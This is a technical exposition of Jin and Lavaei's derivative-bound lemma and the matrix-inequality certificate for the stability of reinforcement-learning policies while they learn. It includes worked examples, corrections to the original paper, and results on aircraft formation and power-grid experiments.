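Jin and Lavaei's lemma splits the change in the policy's output into one term for each partial derivative and puts each term in its own scalar sector. For a policy with 12 inputs and 4 outputs, this gives 48 inequalities instead of 280 trillion conditions at the corners of the box. The lemma uses only the policy's derivative bounds. Jin and Lavaei (2018) point out in a companion conference paper, *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Smoothness for Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, that the certificate therefore doesn't need the exact weights, which change throughout learning.

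### Why one intermediate point is not enough

For a function with one input and one output, the mean-value theorem says that the line through any two points of the graph has the same slope as the tangent somewhere between them. This is why bounds on the derivative are also slope bounds. The theorem extends to several inputs as long as there is only one output. Somewhere on the segment from $y$ to $x$ there is a point $z$ with

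$$f(x) - f(y) = \nabla f(z)\cdot(x-y).$$

With several outputs, there may be no single point that works for all of them. Take $f(t) = (\cos t, \sin t)$. As $t$ goes from 0 to $2\pi$, the output travels once around the unit circle, so the total change is zero. But the derivative $(-\sin t, \cos t)$ has length 1 at every $t$, so it is never zero. Each output's own derivative is zero somewhere, with $-\sin t$ zero at $t = \pi$ and $\cos t$ zero at $t = \pi/2$.

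### Three ways to write the output change

The lemma needs numbers $\delta_{ij}$, one for each output $i$ and input $j$, such that

$$f_i(x) - f_i(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \delta_{ij}\,(x_j - y_j), \qquad l_{ij} \le \delta_{ij} \le u_{ij},$$

where $l_{ij}$ and $u_{ij}$ are the derivative bounds on $\partial f_i/\partial x_j$. They may depend on $x$ and $y$, and nobody has to compute them.

One way to get the $\delta_{ij}$ is to apply the mean-value theorem to each output separately. For output $i$, the theorem gives a point $z_i$ on the segment, and $\delta_{ij}$ is the partial derivative $\partial f_i/\partial x_j$ at $z_i$. These points can differ between outputs, so the matrix of all $\delta_{ij}$ may not be the Jacobian at any single point. Each entry still obeys the bounds because it is a value of the corresponding partial derivative.

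Another way is to change one coordinate at a time. Jin and Lavaei define the *hybrid vectors*

$$h^{(j)} = (y_1, \dots, y_j, x_{j+1}, \dots, x_n),$$

which begin at $h^{(0)} = x$ and end at $h^{(n)} = y$. The total change in output $i$ is the sum of the changes over the $n$ steps. Only coordinate $j$ changes in step $j$, so the one-variable theorem gives

$$f_i(h^{(j-1)}) - f_i(h^{(j)}) = \delta_{ij}\,(x_j - y_j).$$

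This version is practical because anyone who can run the policy can compute the terms by evaluating it at the $n+1$ hybrid vectors.

A third solution is to set $\delta_{ij} = \bar J_{ij}$, where $\bar J$ is the Jacobian averaged along the segment from $y$ to $x$, as in the observer literature. On the circle, the derivative averaged over a full turn is $(0,0)$, which gives the correct change even though the derivative is never $(0,0)$ at any point.

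The three constructions can give different values of $\delta$. For $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ with $x = (1,1)$ and $y = (0,0)$, the output changes by 1. The averaged Jacobian and the mean-value theorem both give $\delta = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The coordinate path passes through $(0,1)$, where $f$ is already zero, so it gives $\delta = (1, 0)$. Both partial derivatives lie between 0 and 1 on the unit square, so either $\delta$ is within the bounds, and the lemma needs only one that is.

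Zemouche, Boutayeb and Bara had already used the mean-value theorem to design observers in *Observer Design for Nonlinear Systems*. *Observer for Lipschitz nonlinear systems* combined the theorem with a sector transformation to raise the largest Lipschitz constant for which an observer can be designed. Jin and Lavaei cite Zemouche and Boutayeb (2013), *On LMI conditions to design observers for Lipschitz nonlinear systems*, for the existence of the $\delta_{ij}$. That paper reformulates the Lipschitz condition to obtain less restrictive matrix inequalities.

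### Where the derivative bounds have to hold

The mean-value theorem and the averaged Jacobian both require the derivative bounds to hold along the whole segment between $x$ and $y$. A convex region contains the segment between any two of its points, so bounds over the region are enough.

Jin and Lavaei state the lemma without requiring the region $\mathcal B$ to be convex, but it can fail when $\mathcal B is not convex. One counterexample is the polar angle $f$, running from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, on the plane outside the unit circle with a cut along the negative $x_1$ axis. Both partial derivatives of $f$ lie between $-1$ and $1$. The points $(-1.5, 0.01)$ and $(-1.5, -0.01)$, on opposite sides of the cut, are only 0.02 apart, but their angles differ by about 6.27, a ratio of more than 300. Requiring convexity fixes the lemma and rarely restricts its use in stability proofs, where the regions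 are usually boxes or ellipsoids, which are convex.

The coordinate path needs a stronger condition than convexity, because its corners can lie outside a convex region. For example, the unit disk contains the points $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ but not the hybrid vector $(0.8, 0.8)$. A box with sides parallel to the axes contains every hybrid vector of its points.

This affects stability proofs, where $y$ is the equilibrium and the region is often a tilted ellipsoid. Consider the ellipse

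$$x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2 \le 0.5.$$

At $(1,1)$ the left side is 0.2, so this point is inside the ellipse. The coordinate path from there to the origin leaves the ellipse, because it passes through $(0,1)$, where the left side is 1. An analyst who uses this path would need derivative bounds on a larger set, such as the smallest box around the ellipse, which has almost three times its area. The segment stays inside, so bounds on the ellipse are enough. Jin and Lavaei use the coordinate path in one later proof, but the derivative bounds there hold for all states, so this problem does not arise.

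### One sector inequality for each entry

Write $d_j = x_j - y_j$ for the change in input $j$, and define

$$q_{ij} = \delta_{ij}\,d_j.$$

This is the part of the change in output $i$ that the decomposition assigns to input $j$. Since $\delta_{ij}$ lies between $l_{ij}$ and $u_{ij}$,

$$(q_{ij} - l_{ij}d_j)(u_{ij}d_j - q_{ij}) = (\delta_{ij} - l_{ij})(u_{ij} - \delta_{ij})\,d_j^2 \ge 0.$$

This is the sector inequality from the one-dimensional case, with $d_j$ as input and $q_{ij}$ as output. Jin and Lavaei write it in terms of the centre of the interval, $c_{ij} = \tfrac12(l_{ij}+u_{ij})$, and its half-width, which we can call $r_{ij} = \tfrac12(u_{ij}-l_{ij})$. Because $r_{ij}^2 - c_{ij}^2 = -l_{ij}u_{ij}$, the inequality becomes

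$$(r_{ij}^2 - c_{ij}^2)\,d_j^2 + 2c_{ij}\,q_{ij}d_j - q_{ij}^2 \ge 0.$$

Rearranged, it says that $|q_{ij} - c_{ij}d_j| \le r_{ij}|d_j|$.

This step loses no information, because the inequalities allow exactly those changes that some matrix in the box can produce. Suppose the numbers $d_j$ and $q_{ij}$ satisfy all $mn$ inequalities, where $m$ is the number of outputs. Where $d_j \neq 0$, the ratio $q_{ij}/d_j$ lies between $l_{ij}$ and $u_{ij}$. Where $d_j = 0$, the inequality reduces to $-q_{ij}^2 \ge 0$, so $q_{ij} = 0$. The description of the policy is still loose if the box contains matrices that the policy never produces.

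The output changes are sums of the $q_{ij}$. With two inputs and two outputs,

$$f(x) - f(y) = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} q_{11} \\ q_{12} \\ q_{21} \\ q_{22} \end{bmatrix} = Wq,$$

and in general row $i$ of $W$ has ones in the $n$ positions that belong to output $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Jin and Lavaei remark that their constraint is not a classical IQC, because it applies to the intermediate vector $q$ and reaches the output only through this linear equation. By contrast, *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) proves a quadratic inequality directly between $x - y$ and $f(x) - f(y)$, by adding up constraints on the network's layers. That needs the weights.

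### The matrix of the constraint

The S-procedure needs a single quadratic form, so we multiply each inequality by its own multiplier $\lambda_{ij} \ge 0$ and add them all up. For a policy with two inputs and one output, such as the pendulum policy, the sum is

$$\begin{bmatrix} d_1 \\ d_2 \\ q_1 \\ q_2 \end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} -\lambda_1 l_1u_1 & 0 & \lambda_1c_1 & 0 \\ 0 & -\lambda_2l_2u_2 & 0 & \lambda_2c_2 \\ \lambda_1c_1 & 0 & -\lambda_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \lambda_2c_2 & 0 & -\lambda_2 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} d_1 \\ d_2 \\ q_1 \\ q_2 \end{bmatrix} \ge 0.$$

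With more outputs the pattern is the same, except that every output adds a term to the upper left block. The general matrix is

$$M(\lambda) = \begin{bmatrix} D & N \\ N^\top & -\Lambda \end{bmatrix},$$

where

- $D$ is an $n \times n$ diagonal matrix with entries $-\sum_i \lambda_{ij}l_{ij}u_{ij}$;
- $N$ places $m$ diagonal blocks side by side, and the block for output $i$ has entries $\lambda_{ij}c_{ij}$;
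- $\Lambda$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda_{ij}$.

The lemma states that

$$\begin{bmatrix} x-y \\ q \end{bmatrix}^\top M(\lambda) \begin{bmatrix} x-y \\ q \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every choice of } \lambda_{ij} \ge 0.$$

For the policy with 12 inputs and 4 outputs, $M$ has $12 + 48 = 60$ rows and 48 multipliers. Once the bounds are fixed, $M$ depends linearly on the multipliers, so a solver can search for the multipliers and the Lyapunov matrix $P$ together. The closed-loop test sets $y$ to the equilibrium and adds $M(\lambda)$ to the matrix that describes the plant.

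The matrix printed in Jin and Lavaei (2018) has a sign error. Its off-diagonal blocks contain $-\lambda_{ij}c_{ij}$, but the scalar inequality in their proof and a second copy of the matrix later in the paper have a plus sign, which agrees with the derivation above. Reversing the sign changes the sector from $[l_{ij}, u_{ij}]$ to $[-u_{ij}, -l_{ij}]$, so the test would apply to a policy that responds in the opposite direction. The error has no effect when the bounds are symmetric, because the centre $c_{ij}$ is then zero, but it matters when they are one-sided, so implementations should use the scalar inequality.

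Earlier constraints for several inputs and outputs covered fewer functions. According to Jin and Lavaei, the extension of the Zames-Falb constraint to vector-valued functions holds only for gradients of convex functions. Such a gradient has as many outputs as inputs and a symmetric Jacobian, which a trained policy is unlikely to have unless it is designed to. The extended constraint therefore does not apply to the pendulum policy, which has two inputs and one output. The new constraint allows outputs that rise with a measurement in one region and fall in another, provided the derivative bounds include both slopes.

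### Networks with ReLU units

The derivation so far assumes that the policy is differentiable. A network with ReLU units, which compute $\max\{0,x\}$, is piecewise linear and is not differentiable where its gradient jumps between pieces. Jin and Lavaei cover this case with the *generalized gradient*, which at a given point is the smallest convex set containing every limit of gradients taken at differentiable points approaching it. For a single ReLU, this set is $\{0\}$ when $x < 0$, $\{1\}$ when $x > 0$, and the interval $[0,1]$ when $x = 0$. The lemma holds unchanged if $l_{ij}$ and $u_{ij}$ bound the generalized partial derivatives.

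The function $f(x) = \max\{0,x\} - 2\max\{0,x-1\}$ shows why this works. Its slope is 0 up to $x = 0$, then 1 up to $x = 1$, and $-1$ after that. Between $x = 0.5$ and $x = 3$ it falls from 0.5 to $-1$, so the line through these two points has slope $-0.6$. No tangent has this slope, but the generalized gradient at the kink $x = 1$ is $[-1,1]$, which contains it. The average slope over the interval is also $-0.6$, since one fifth of the interval has slope 1 and four fifths have slope $-1$.

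With several inputs, the segment from $y$ to $x$ may run along a crease, where the gradient doesn't exist. Almost every nearby parallel segment avoids running along a crease, and the bounds hold on those segments. Since the network is continuous, the bounds also hold in the limit, on the original segment. For a ReLU network, it is therefore enough to bound the gradients of the linear pieces that the region touches.

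The derivative that a software library returns at a crease may be misleading. Libraries commonly set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. For the function $\max\{0,x\} - \max\{0,-x\}$, which equals $x$, this rule gives a derivative of 0 at the origin, although the true derivative is 1. Adding the generalized gradients of the two terms gives the interval $[0,2]$, which is looser than necessary but contains the true derivative.

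### A worked example with two unrelated outputs

Jin and Lavaei illustrate the lemma with

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \big(\tanh(0.5x_1) - a x_1,\ \sin x_2\big), \qquad |a| \le 0.1,$$

where $a$ is a fixed but unknown number. The slope of $\tanh(0.5x_1)$ lies between 0 and 0.5, so allowing for $a$ gives $[-0.1, 0.6]$ for the first output. The slope of $\sin x_2$ lies in $[-1,1]$. The other two partial derivatives are zero. As a single number, the Lipschitz constant of the whole function is 1, because of the sine.

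For the first output the centre is $c_{11} = 0.25$ and the half-width is $r_{11} = 0.35$, so the two nontrivial inequalities are

$$0.06\,d_1^2 + 0.5\,q_{11}d_1 - q_{11}^2 \ge 0, \qquad d_2^2 - q_{22}^2 \ge 0.$$

The zero bounds also give $-q_{12}^2 \ge 0$ and $-q_{21}^2 \ge 0$, which remove the cross terms. To check the first inequality, take $a = 0.1$ and compare $x_1 = 1$ with the origin. The output is $\tanh(0.5) - 0.1 \approx 0.362$, and the left side is $0.06 + 0.181 - 0.131 \approx 0.110$. With the misprinted sign, the left side would be $0.06 - 0.181 - 0.131 \approx -0.252$, and the function would violate the constraint.

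The Lipschitz constraint for the same function is

$$|x-y|^2 - |f(x)-f(y)|^2 \ge 0.$$

It also admits functions whose first output is $x_1$ or $-x_1$, and functions that swap $x_1$ and $x_2$. These extra functions can prevent certification. One example is the plant $\dot x_1 = -0.8x_1 + f_1$, $\dot x_2 = -1.5x_2 + f_2$. With the entry bounds, each state is an instance of the scalar example, which the matrix inequality certifies whenever the upper slope limit is below the plant's own decay rate. The slope limits are 0.6 and 1, and the decay rates are 0.8 and 1.5, so the test succeeds. But the Lipschitz constraint admits $f_1 = x_1$, which gives $\dot x_1 = 0.2x_1$, so $x_1$ grows and no proof that uses only the Lipschitz constant can certify this plant.

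### When a Lipschitz constant is tighter

Jin and Lavaei go on to claim that their constraint contains the Lipschitz constraint as a special case. For a function with Lipschitz constant $l$, they set every derivative bound to $\pm l$, give all entries of the first output the same multiplier $\lambda$, and set the other multipliers to zero. The constraint then becomes

$$\lambda\Big(l^2\sum_j d_j^2 - \sum_j q_{1j}^2\Big) \ge 0.$$

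The Lipschitz constraint, however, involves the square of the whole output change. For the first output, this is $\big(\sum_j q_{1j}\big)^2$ rather than $\sum_j q_{1j}^2$. The two are equal when there is one input and one output. With $n$ inputs, the square of the sum can be up to $n$ times the sum of the squares. The reduced constraint also does not limit any output except the first.

No other choice of multipliers makes the claim true. With two inputs, the function $f(x_1,x_2) = l(x_1+x_2)$ satisfies every entry bound, and therefore the lemma's inequality for every $\lambda$. But its gradient has length $l\sqrt2$, so it violates the Lipschitz constraint with constant $l$. In the plane of the two partial derivatives, the Lipschitz constraint allows a disc of radius $l$, and the entry bounds allow the square that circumscribes it. With $m$ outputs and $n$ inputs, the Lipschitz constant of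 a function that satisfies the entry bounds can reach $l\sqrt{mn}$, which is about $6.9\,l$ for 12 inputs and 4 outputs.

The difference can decide whether a proof exists. Let the plant be

$$\dot x = -1.2\,x + b\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1),$$

with a policy $u = \pi(x_1,x_2)$ that is zero at the origin. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, then $|u| \le |x|$, and $V = |x|^2$ satisfies

$$\dot V = -2.4\,|x|^2 + 2(b\cdot x)\,u \le -0.4\,|x|^2,$$

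so the closed loop converges. If all we know is that both partial derivatives lie in $[-1,1]$, then $u = x_1 + x_2$ is possible. Under this policy the component of the state along $b$ obeys $\dot s = (\sqrt2 - 1.2)\,s$ and grows. Entry bounds can certify this plant only if $l < 1.2/\sqrt2 \approx 0.85$.

### What sparsity and known signs add

In a sparse policy, each output depends on only a few inputs, so the other partial derivatives are zero. Setting their bounds to zero excludes matrices with nonzero entries in those positions and shrinks the gap between the box and the Lipschitz ball. If each output depends on at most $k$ inputs and each input affects at most $p$ outputs, then any function in the box has a Lipschitz constant of at most $l\sqrt{kp}$. In the example with tanh and sine, $k = p = 1$, so the factor $\sqrt{kp}$ is 1. The entry bounds are then at least as tight as a Lipschitz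 constant equal to the largest of them, and they also exclude cross-coupling.

Known signs also help by moving the centre of the constraint away from zero. A Lipschitz constraint is centred on zero, so it treats slopes of $+l$ and $-l$ alike. If a partial derivative is instead known to lie in $[-0.1\,l,\ l]$, the interval has centre $0.45\,l$ and half-width $0.55\,l$. The proof can then treat the centre as known linear feedback, leaving only the remaining $\pm 0.55\,l$ as uncertainty. In the scalar example, the sector $[-3, 0.5]$ excluded $q = 3x$, which makes the state grow, but a Lipschitz constant of 3 would have allowed it.

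Jin and Lavaei measured both effects with their closed-loop test, on a formation of four aircraft and on a model of the New England power grid. They looked for the largest constant $l$ that the test could certify under each description of the policy:

| Task | Lipschitz constraint alone | Entry bounds with sparsity | Sparsity and one-sided signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight formation | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
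| Power grid | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

For the aircraft, sparsity may matter more than the rise from 0.8 to 1.2 suggests. Each aircraft's policy uses only the distances to its neighbours, so only 6 of the joint policy's 60 partial derivatives can be nonzero. If all six can reach 1.2, the joint policy can have a Lipschitz constant of about 2.2. That is almost three times what the Lipschitz constraint allows, if its 0.8 is a limit on the joint policy.

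One-sided bounds roughly double the certified constant again, but they only slightly widen the range of permitted slopes. On the power grid, symmetric bounds of $\pm 0.6$ span 1.2, while the interval from $-0.11$ to 1.1 spans 1.21. For the aircraft, the span rises from 2.4 to 2.75. Most of the gain comes from moving the interval to the side where the policy operates. One could shift a Lipschitz constraint the same way by centring it on a known matrix $C$ and bounding $f(x) - f(y) - C(x-y)$, so the benefit of known signs is not specific to entry bounds.

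Jin and Lavaei also inferred the signs from training instead of proving them. When a partial derivative had kept the same sign over recent training iterations, they set a one-sided bound with a margin of $0.1\,l$ on the other side. This is a sensible guess, but the derivative could change sign at states the policy has not visited. The certificate needs bounds that hold over the whole region, and computing them for a given network is a separate problem.

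### Using both constraints together

An analyst who knows both the entry bounds and a Lipschitz constant $\xi$ does not have to choose. Since $f(x)-f(y) = Wq$, the Lipschitz constraint is also a quadratic inequality in $x-y$ and $q$. With its own multiplier $\lambda_0 \ge 0$ it simply adds a term to the matrix:

$$M(\lambda) + \lambda_0 \begin{bmatrix} \xi^2 I & 0 \\ 0 & -W^\top W \end{bmatrix}.$$

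The sum is still linear in the multipliers, so the search remains convex. The solver can set $\lambda_0$ to zero if the extra constraint doesn't help. The block $W^\top W$ contains the products $q_{ij}q_{ik}$ that $M(\lambda)$ lacks, and these products limit how much several inputs together can change one output.

Combining the bounds on the partial derivatives with the Lipschitz constant can give a tighter constraint than either alone. Suppose a policy with two inputs and one output has partial derivatives within $\pm 0.5$ and $\pm 1$, and a Lipschitz constant of 1. In the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the derivative bounds limit its slope to $1.5/\sqrt2 \approx 1.06$ and the Lipschitz constant limits it to 1. Among gradients that satisfy both constraints, $(0.5, 0.866)$ gives the largest slope in that direction, about 0.97.

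## 2018: the closed-loop certificate for a policy that is still learning

The lemma describes the policy alone. To certify the closed loop, Jin and Lavaei combine the matrix $M(\lambda)$ with a matrix that describes the plant. A solver then searches for a quadratic function $V$ and multipliers that make the combination negative definite. If it finds them, the closed loop has a finite L2 gain, even while a learning algorithm keeps changing the policy's weights.

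### The loop and its matrix inequality

Theorem 3.3 of their paper covers a linear plant with a learned policy and added noise:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu, \qquad u = \pi(x) + e.$$

The signal $e$ is the learning algorithm's exploration noise, which Jin and Lavaei reduce during training and set to zero at deployment. They take the whole state as the output, so the aim is to prove

$$\int_0^T |x(t)|^2\,dt \le \gamma^2 \int_0^T |e(t)|^2\,dt \quad \text{for every } T \ge 0.$$

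The equilibrium is the origin, with $\pi(0) = 0$. Setting $y = 0$ in the lemma gives $\pi(x) = Wq$, where $q$ has one entry for each partial derivative. With the blocks $D$, $N$ and $\Lambda$ of $M(\lambda)$, the theorem requires

$$\begin{bmatrix} A^\top P + PA + D + \tfrac1\gamma I & PBW + N & PB \\ W^\top B^\top P + N^\top & -\Lambda & 0 \\ B^\top P & 0 & -\gamma I \end{bmatrix} \prec 0, \qquad P \succeq 0,\ \lambda_{ij} \ge 0.$$

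The size of this matrix depends on the number of states and actions, but not on the number of weights or layers in the network. The four-aircraft example below has 15 states, 4 actions and 60 partial derivatives, so the matrix for a linear plant has 79 rows. Sparsity fixes 54 of the 60 entries of $q$ at zero, and dropping them leaves 25 rows.

Because $\gamma$ appears both as $1/\gamma$ and as $-\gamma$, Jin and Lavaei start from a small $\gamma$ and increase it until the solver succeeds. Multiplying the whole matrix by $\gamma$ and treating $\gamma P$ and $\gamma\lambda_{ij}$ as the new unknowns avoids this search. The two terms become $I$ and $-\gamma^2 I$, so the matrix is linear in $\gamma^2$ and a single semidefinite program finds the smallest gain that the test can certify. The user still has to choose the derivative bounds beforehand and repeat the calculation for each choice.

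### The proof

Let $V(x) = x^\top P x$, which control engineers call a storage function when it serves to bound a gain. Multiply the matrix from the left by the row vector $(x^\top, q^\top, e^\top)$ and from the right by its transpose. The terms that contain $P$ add up to

$$2x^\top P\,(Ax + BWq + Be) = \dot V,$$

because $Wq$ is the policy's action. The terms that contain multipliers add up to the lemma's quadratic form. Since the matrix is negative definite,

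$$\dot V + \begin{bmatrix} x \\ q \end{bmatrix}^\top M(\lambda) \begin{bmatrix} x \\ q \end{bmatrix} + \tfrac1\gamma |x|^2 - \gamma |e|^2 \le 0.$$

By the lemma, the second term is non-negative for the actual policy. Dropping it leaves

$$\dot V \le \gamma |e|^2 - \tfrac1\gamma |x|^2.$$

Integrating from 0 to $T$ gives

$$V(x(T)) - V(x(0)) \le \gamma \int_0^T |e|^2\,dt - \tfrac1\gamma \int_0^T |x|^2\,dt.$$

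If the loop starts at the equilibrium, $V(x(0)) = 0$ and $V(x(T)) \ge 0$, so multiplying by $\gamma$ gives the gain bound. For any other starting state, the right-hand side has an additional term $\gamma V(x(0))$.

The same inequality also proves convergence when there is no noise. It becomes $\dot V \le -|x|^2/\gamma$, so $V$ decreases at every nonzero state, and $V$ is zero only at the origin. The loop therefore converges to the origin from every starting state if the derivative bounds hold everywhere.

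The theorem also assumes that the plant is stable without the policy, but this proof doesn't use that assumption. When every interval $[l_{ij}, u_{ij}]$ contains zero, the test must cover the policy that always outputs zero, so it can succeed only if the plant is stable. An unstable plant can pass when the intervals exclude zero. For example, $\dot x = x + q$ with $q$ in the sector $[-3,-2]$ satisfies the noise-free inequality with $P = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$.

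The stable scalar plant $\dot x = -x + q + e$, with $q$ in the sector $[-3, 0.5]$, shows how tight the gain bound can be. With $P = 2.5$, $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\gamma^2 = 5$, the rescaled matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1.75 & 0.625 & 2.5 \\ 0.625 & -1.5 & 0 \\ 2.5 & 0 & -5 \end{bmatrix},$$

which is negative definite, so the gain is at most $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. Better choices of $P$ and $\lambda$ certify any gain above 2, and for a general sector $[a,b]$ any gain above $1/(1-b)$. The policy $q = 0.5x$ turns the loop into $\dot x = -0.5x + e$, which has a gain of exactly 2, so no valid test could certify less.

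### Changing the weights during operation

The proof applies the lemma separately at each time $t$, so it requires only that the current policy, $\pi_t$, satisfy the derivative bounds. Neither $P$ nor the multipliers depend on the weights. An update may change the action abruptly, but the state is continuous, so $V$ does not jump. The learning algorithm can therefore change the weights at any speed, as long as the policy satisfies the bounds. The earlier method from Colorado State University also had to limit how fast the weights changed.

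Exploration noise that never stops has infinite energy, but the gain bound holds over every finite horizon $T$. Dividing both sides of the bound by $T$ shows that the average of $|x|^2$ is at most $\gamma^2$ times the average of $|e|^2$.

Jin and Lavaei set $\pi(0) = 0$ without loss of generality, which is harmless for a fixed policy because one can move the origin to the equilibrium. But if the network has bias terms, each update during learning can move the equilibrium. The lemma then applies to $\pi_t(x) - \pi_t(0)$, and the offset $\pi_t(0)$ acts as an additional disturbance that may never fade. Subtracting $\pi_t(0)$ from every action removes this disturbance.

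Once training stops and the policy is frozen, the same $P$ can also be used to show that all trajectories approach one another, whether or not the policy has an offset. By the averaged-Jacobian identity, the difference $d$ between any two trajectories obeys $\dot d = (A + B\bar J(t))\,d$, with $\bar J(t)$ inside the derivative bounds, so $d^\top P d$ decreases. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) studies this kind of convergence using contraction theory, which concerns the distance between neighbouring trajectories. It gives a condition on the policy's Jacobian at every state, which it presents as necessary and sufficient. In this condition, a matrix $M(x,t)$ that can vary with state and time replaces the constant $P$. This admits more policies but requires finding a matrix-valued function instead of a single matrix.

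### Nonlinear plants

Theorem 3.4 adds a nonlinear part to the plant,

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + g_t(x),$$

where $g_t$ may be uncertain and may change slowly with time. Jin and Lavaei describe $g_t$ by an integral quadratic constraint. A stable linear filter takes $x$ and $v = g_t(x)$ as inputs and produces a signal $z$ that satisfies

$$\int_0^T z^\top M_g\,z\,dt \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } T \ge 0.$$

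The matrix inequality gains rows for the filter's internal state $\psi$ and for $v$, and $V$ becomes a quadratic function of $x$ and $\psi$ together. The same multiplication as before gives

$$\dot V + z^\top M_g z + \begin{bmatrix} x \\ q \end{bmatrix}^\top M(\lambda) \begin{bmatrix} x \\ q \end{bmatrix} \le \gamma|e|^2 - \tfrac1\gamma|x|^2.$$

The second term may be negative at some instants, contrary to the printed proof, because the constraint limits only its integral. The conclusion still holds because the next step integrates the whole inequality.

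The constraint must hold up to every finite $T$. Jin and Lavaei use Zames-Falb constraints in both experiments. These hold up to every finite $T$ when the filter compares the present output only with present and past inputs, but not in general. With such a filter and a non-decreasing function with antiderivative $F$, the derivation of the Zames-Falb inequality leaves the integral of $F(v(t))$ over the last $\tau$ seconds before $T$, where $v$ is now the function's input. This integral cannot be negative because $F \ge 0$.

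### How much the certificate gives away

Jin and Lavaei compare the original loop with a surrogate to find out how much the test loses by rejecting stable loops. A component $\tilde\pi$ of the surrogate loop outputs the parts $q_{ij}$ separately, and the plant receives their sums $Wq$. Each $q_{ij}$ need only lie between $l_{ij}x_j$ and $u_{ij}x_j$. Changing one coordinate of $x$ at a time splits any policy within the derivative bounds into such parts, so if the surrogate loop is stable for all such components, the original loop is stable for all such policies.

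Theorem 3.13 goes the other way. If the surrogate loop is stable for the whole class of components, the matrix inequality has a solution. The proof takes any signal $q$ of unit energy, lets $x$ be the plant's response to it, and computes for each entry

$$\phi_{ij} = r_{ij}^2\,\|x_j\|^2 - \|q_{ij} - c_{ij}\,x_j\|^2,$$

where each squared norm is the energy of a signal. If every $\phi_{ij}$ were non-negative, some component in the class would turn $x$ back into $q$. The loop could then sustain this signal without any input, which contradicts stability. So for every $q$, at least one $\phi_{ij}$ is negative, and a further argument shows that the vector of all $\phi_{ij}$ stays a fixed distance away from the region where none is negative.

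To get multipliers from this, the closure of the set of possible vectors $\phi$ must be convex. If one of two signals is delayed by a very long time, the two hardly overlap, so the $\phi_{ij}$ of a weighted sum are almost exactly the weighted averages of the two signals' values. A hyperplane therefore separates the possible vectors from the non-negative ones. Its coefficients are the multipliers $\lambda_{ij}$, and the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov lemma supplies $P$. The delay argument shows that the S-procedure is lossless here, although with several constraints it can in general fail to prove a true statement.

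Jin and Lavaei point to the splitting as a potential source of conservatism. In the example of the spring with friction 0.2, the lowest stiffness, 1, can be treated as part of the plant, while the policy supplies the rest of the restoring force as a function of position alone, up to a total stiffness of $b$. With a fixed policy, the loop converges for every $b$. In the surrogate loop, the part assigned to position only has to lie between two multiples of the position, and it may also depend on velocity. It can therefore switch stiffness in time with the motion, which destabilizes the loop when $b$ exceeds about 1.73. A learner that changes its weights at the right moments could do the same. The splitting is therefore conservative for a frozen policy, because it rules out stiffnesses above about 1.73 even though the loop converges there, but it adds no conservatism for a policy that can change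 arbitrarily fast.

The test fails earlier, at $b = 1.44$, because of the components that the proof of Theorem 3.13 allows, not because of the splitting. The surrogate's definition limits each part at every instant, but the proof uses a wider class of components that satisfy the limits only in terms of energy over time, so they can have memory. With $b = 1.44$, for example, such a component could add to the middle stiffness of 1.22 a force of 0.22 times the displacement that lags the motion by about a quarter of a cycle, which is just enough to cancel the friction. Components that obey the limits at every instant cannot do this, and at $b = 1.6$ they all leave the loop stable, even though the matrix inequality has no solution. The theorem is therefore true only for the wider class, and the certificate sacrifices performance to guard against memory that a feedforward network doesn't have.

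### Keeping the policy within the bounds

The certificate gives a limit, and training has to respect it. Jin and Lavaei train with trust region policy optimization, an algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy, and add two penalties to its objective. One is

$$\sum_t \|u_{t-1} - \pi(x_t)\|^2,$$

which discourages large changes of action between consecutive steps. The other penalizes the policy's gradient along the observed trajectories. The printed formula differentiates with respect to the weights, but the stated aim of a smooth policy, and the older technique of "double backpropagation" that they cite, require the derivative with respect to the input. They choose the coefficients so that each penalty is about 1 to 5 percent of the main objective.

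Penalties encourage small gradients without guaranteeing them. Jin and Lavaei therefore add a hard limit. If the network's Lipschitz constant $l(\pi)$ exceeds the certified value $l^\circ$, they multiply each of the $n_L$ weight matrices by

$$\left(\frac{l^\circ}{l(\pi)}\right)^{1/n_L}.$$

When $l(\pi)$ is the product of the layers' norms, a common upper bound, this scaling reduces $l(\pi)$ to exactly $l^\circ$. The true Lipschitz constant need not change by the same factor, because smaller weights also change how much the units saturate. For the power grid experiment, a figure caption describes a simpler version that shrinks only the last layer. Since that layer is linear, shrinking it multiplies every partial derivative by the same factor, so the true Lipschitz constant changes by exactly that factor for any network.

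In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020) scale each layer's weight matrix to a chosen norm $\delta_i$, so the policy's gain is at most the product of the $\delta_i$. If this product times the plant's gain is below 1, the small-gain theorem proves that the loop is stable. For a linear plant, Jin and Lavaei's test with only a Lipschitz constraint amounts to the same condition. Takase and colleagues call this condition highly conservative and note that it cannot be applied to a plant with infinite gain, such as the linearized upright pendulum.

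### Four aircraft in formation

In the first experiment, four aircraft have to take up a line with fixed distances between neighbours. Each follows the model

$$\ddot z = v, \qquad \ddot\theta = 10\,(\sin\theta + v),$$

where $z$ is its horizontal position, $\theta$ its roll angle and $v$ its control input. An existing feedback rule stabilizes the speed and angle of each aircraft. The linearized formation still has an eigenvalue at zero, so Jin and Lavaei add a linear controller that makes it stable, and the learned policies work on top of that.

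The nonlinear part of the plant is $\sin\theta - \theta$, whose slope is between $-1$ and 0 as long as the angle stays within 90 degrees of level. Theorem 3.4 certifies Lipschitz constants up to 1.2 with sparsity but no assumption about signs. Jin and Lavaei report that the policies stayed within this limit throughout learning.

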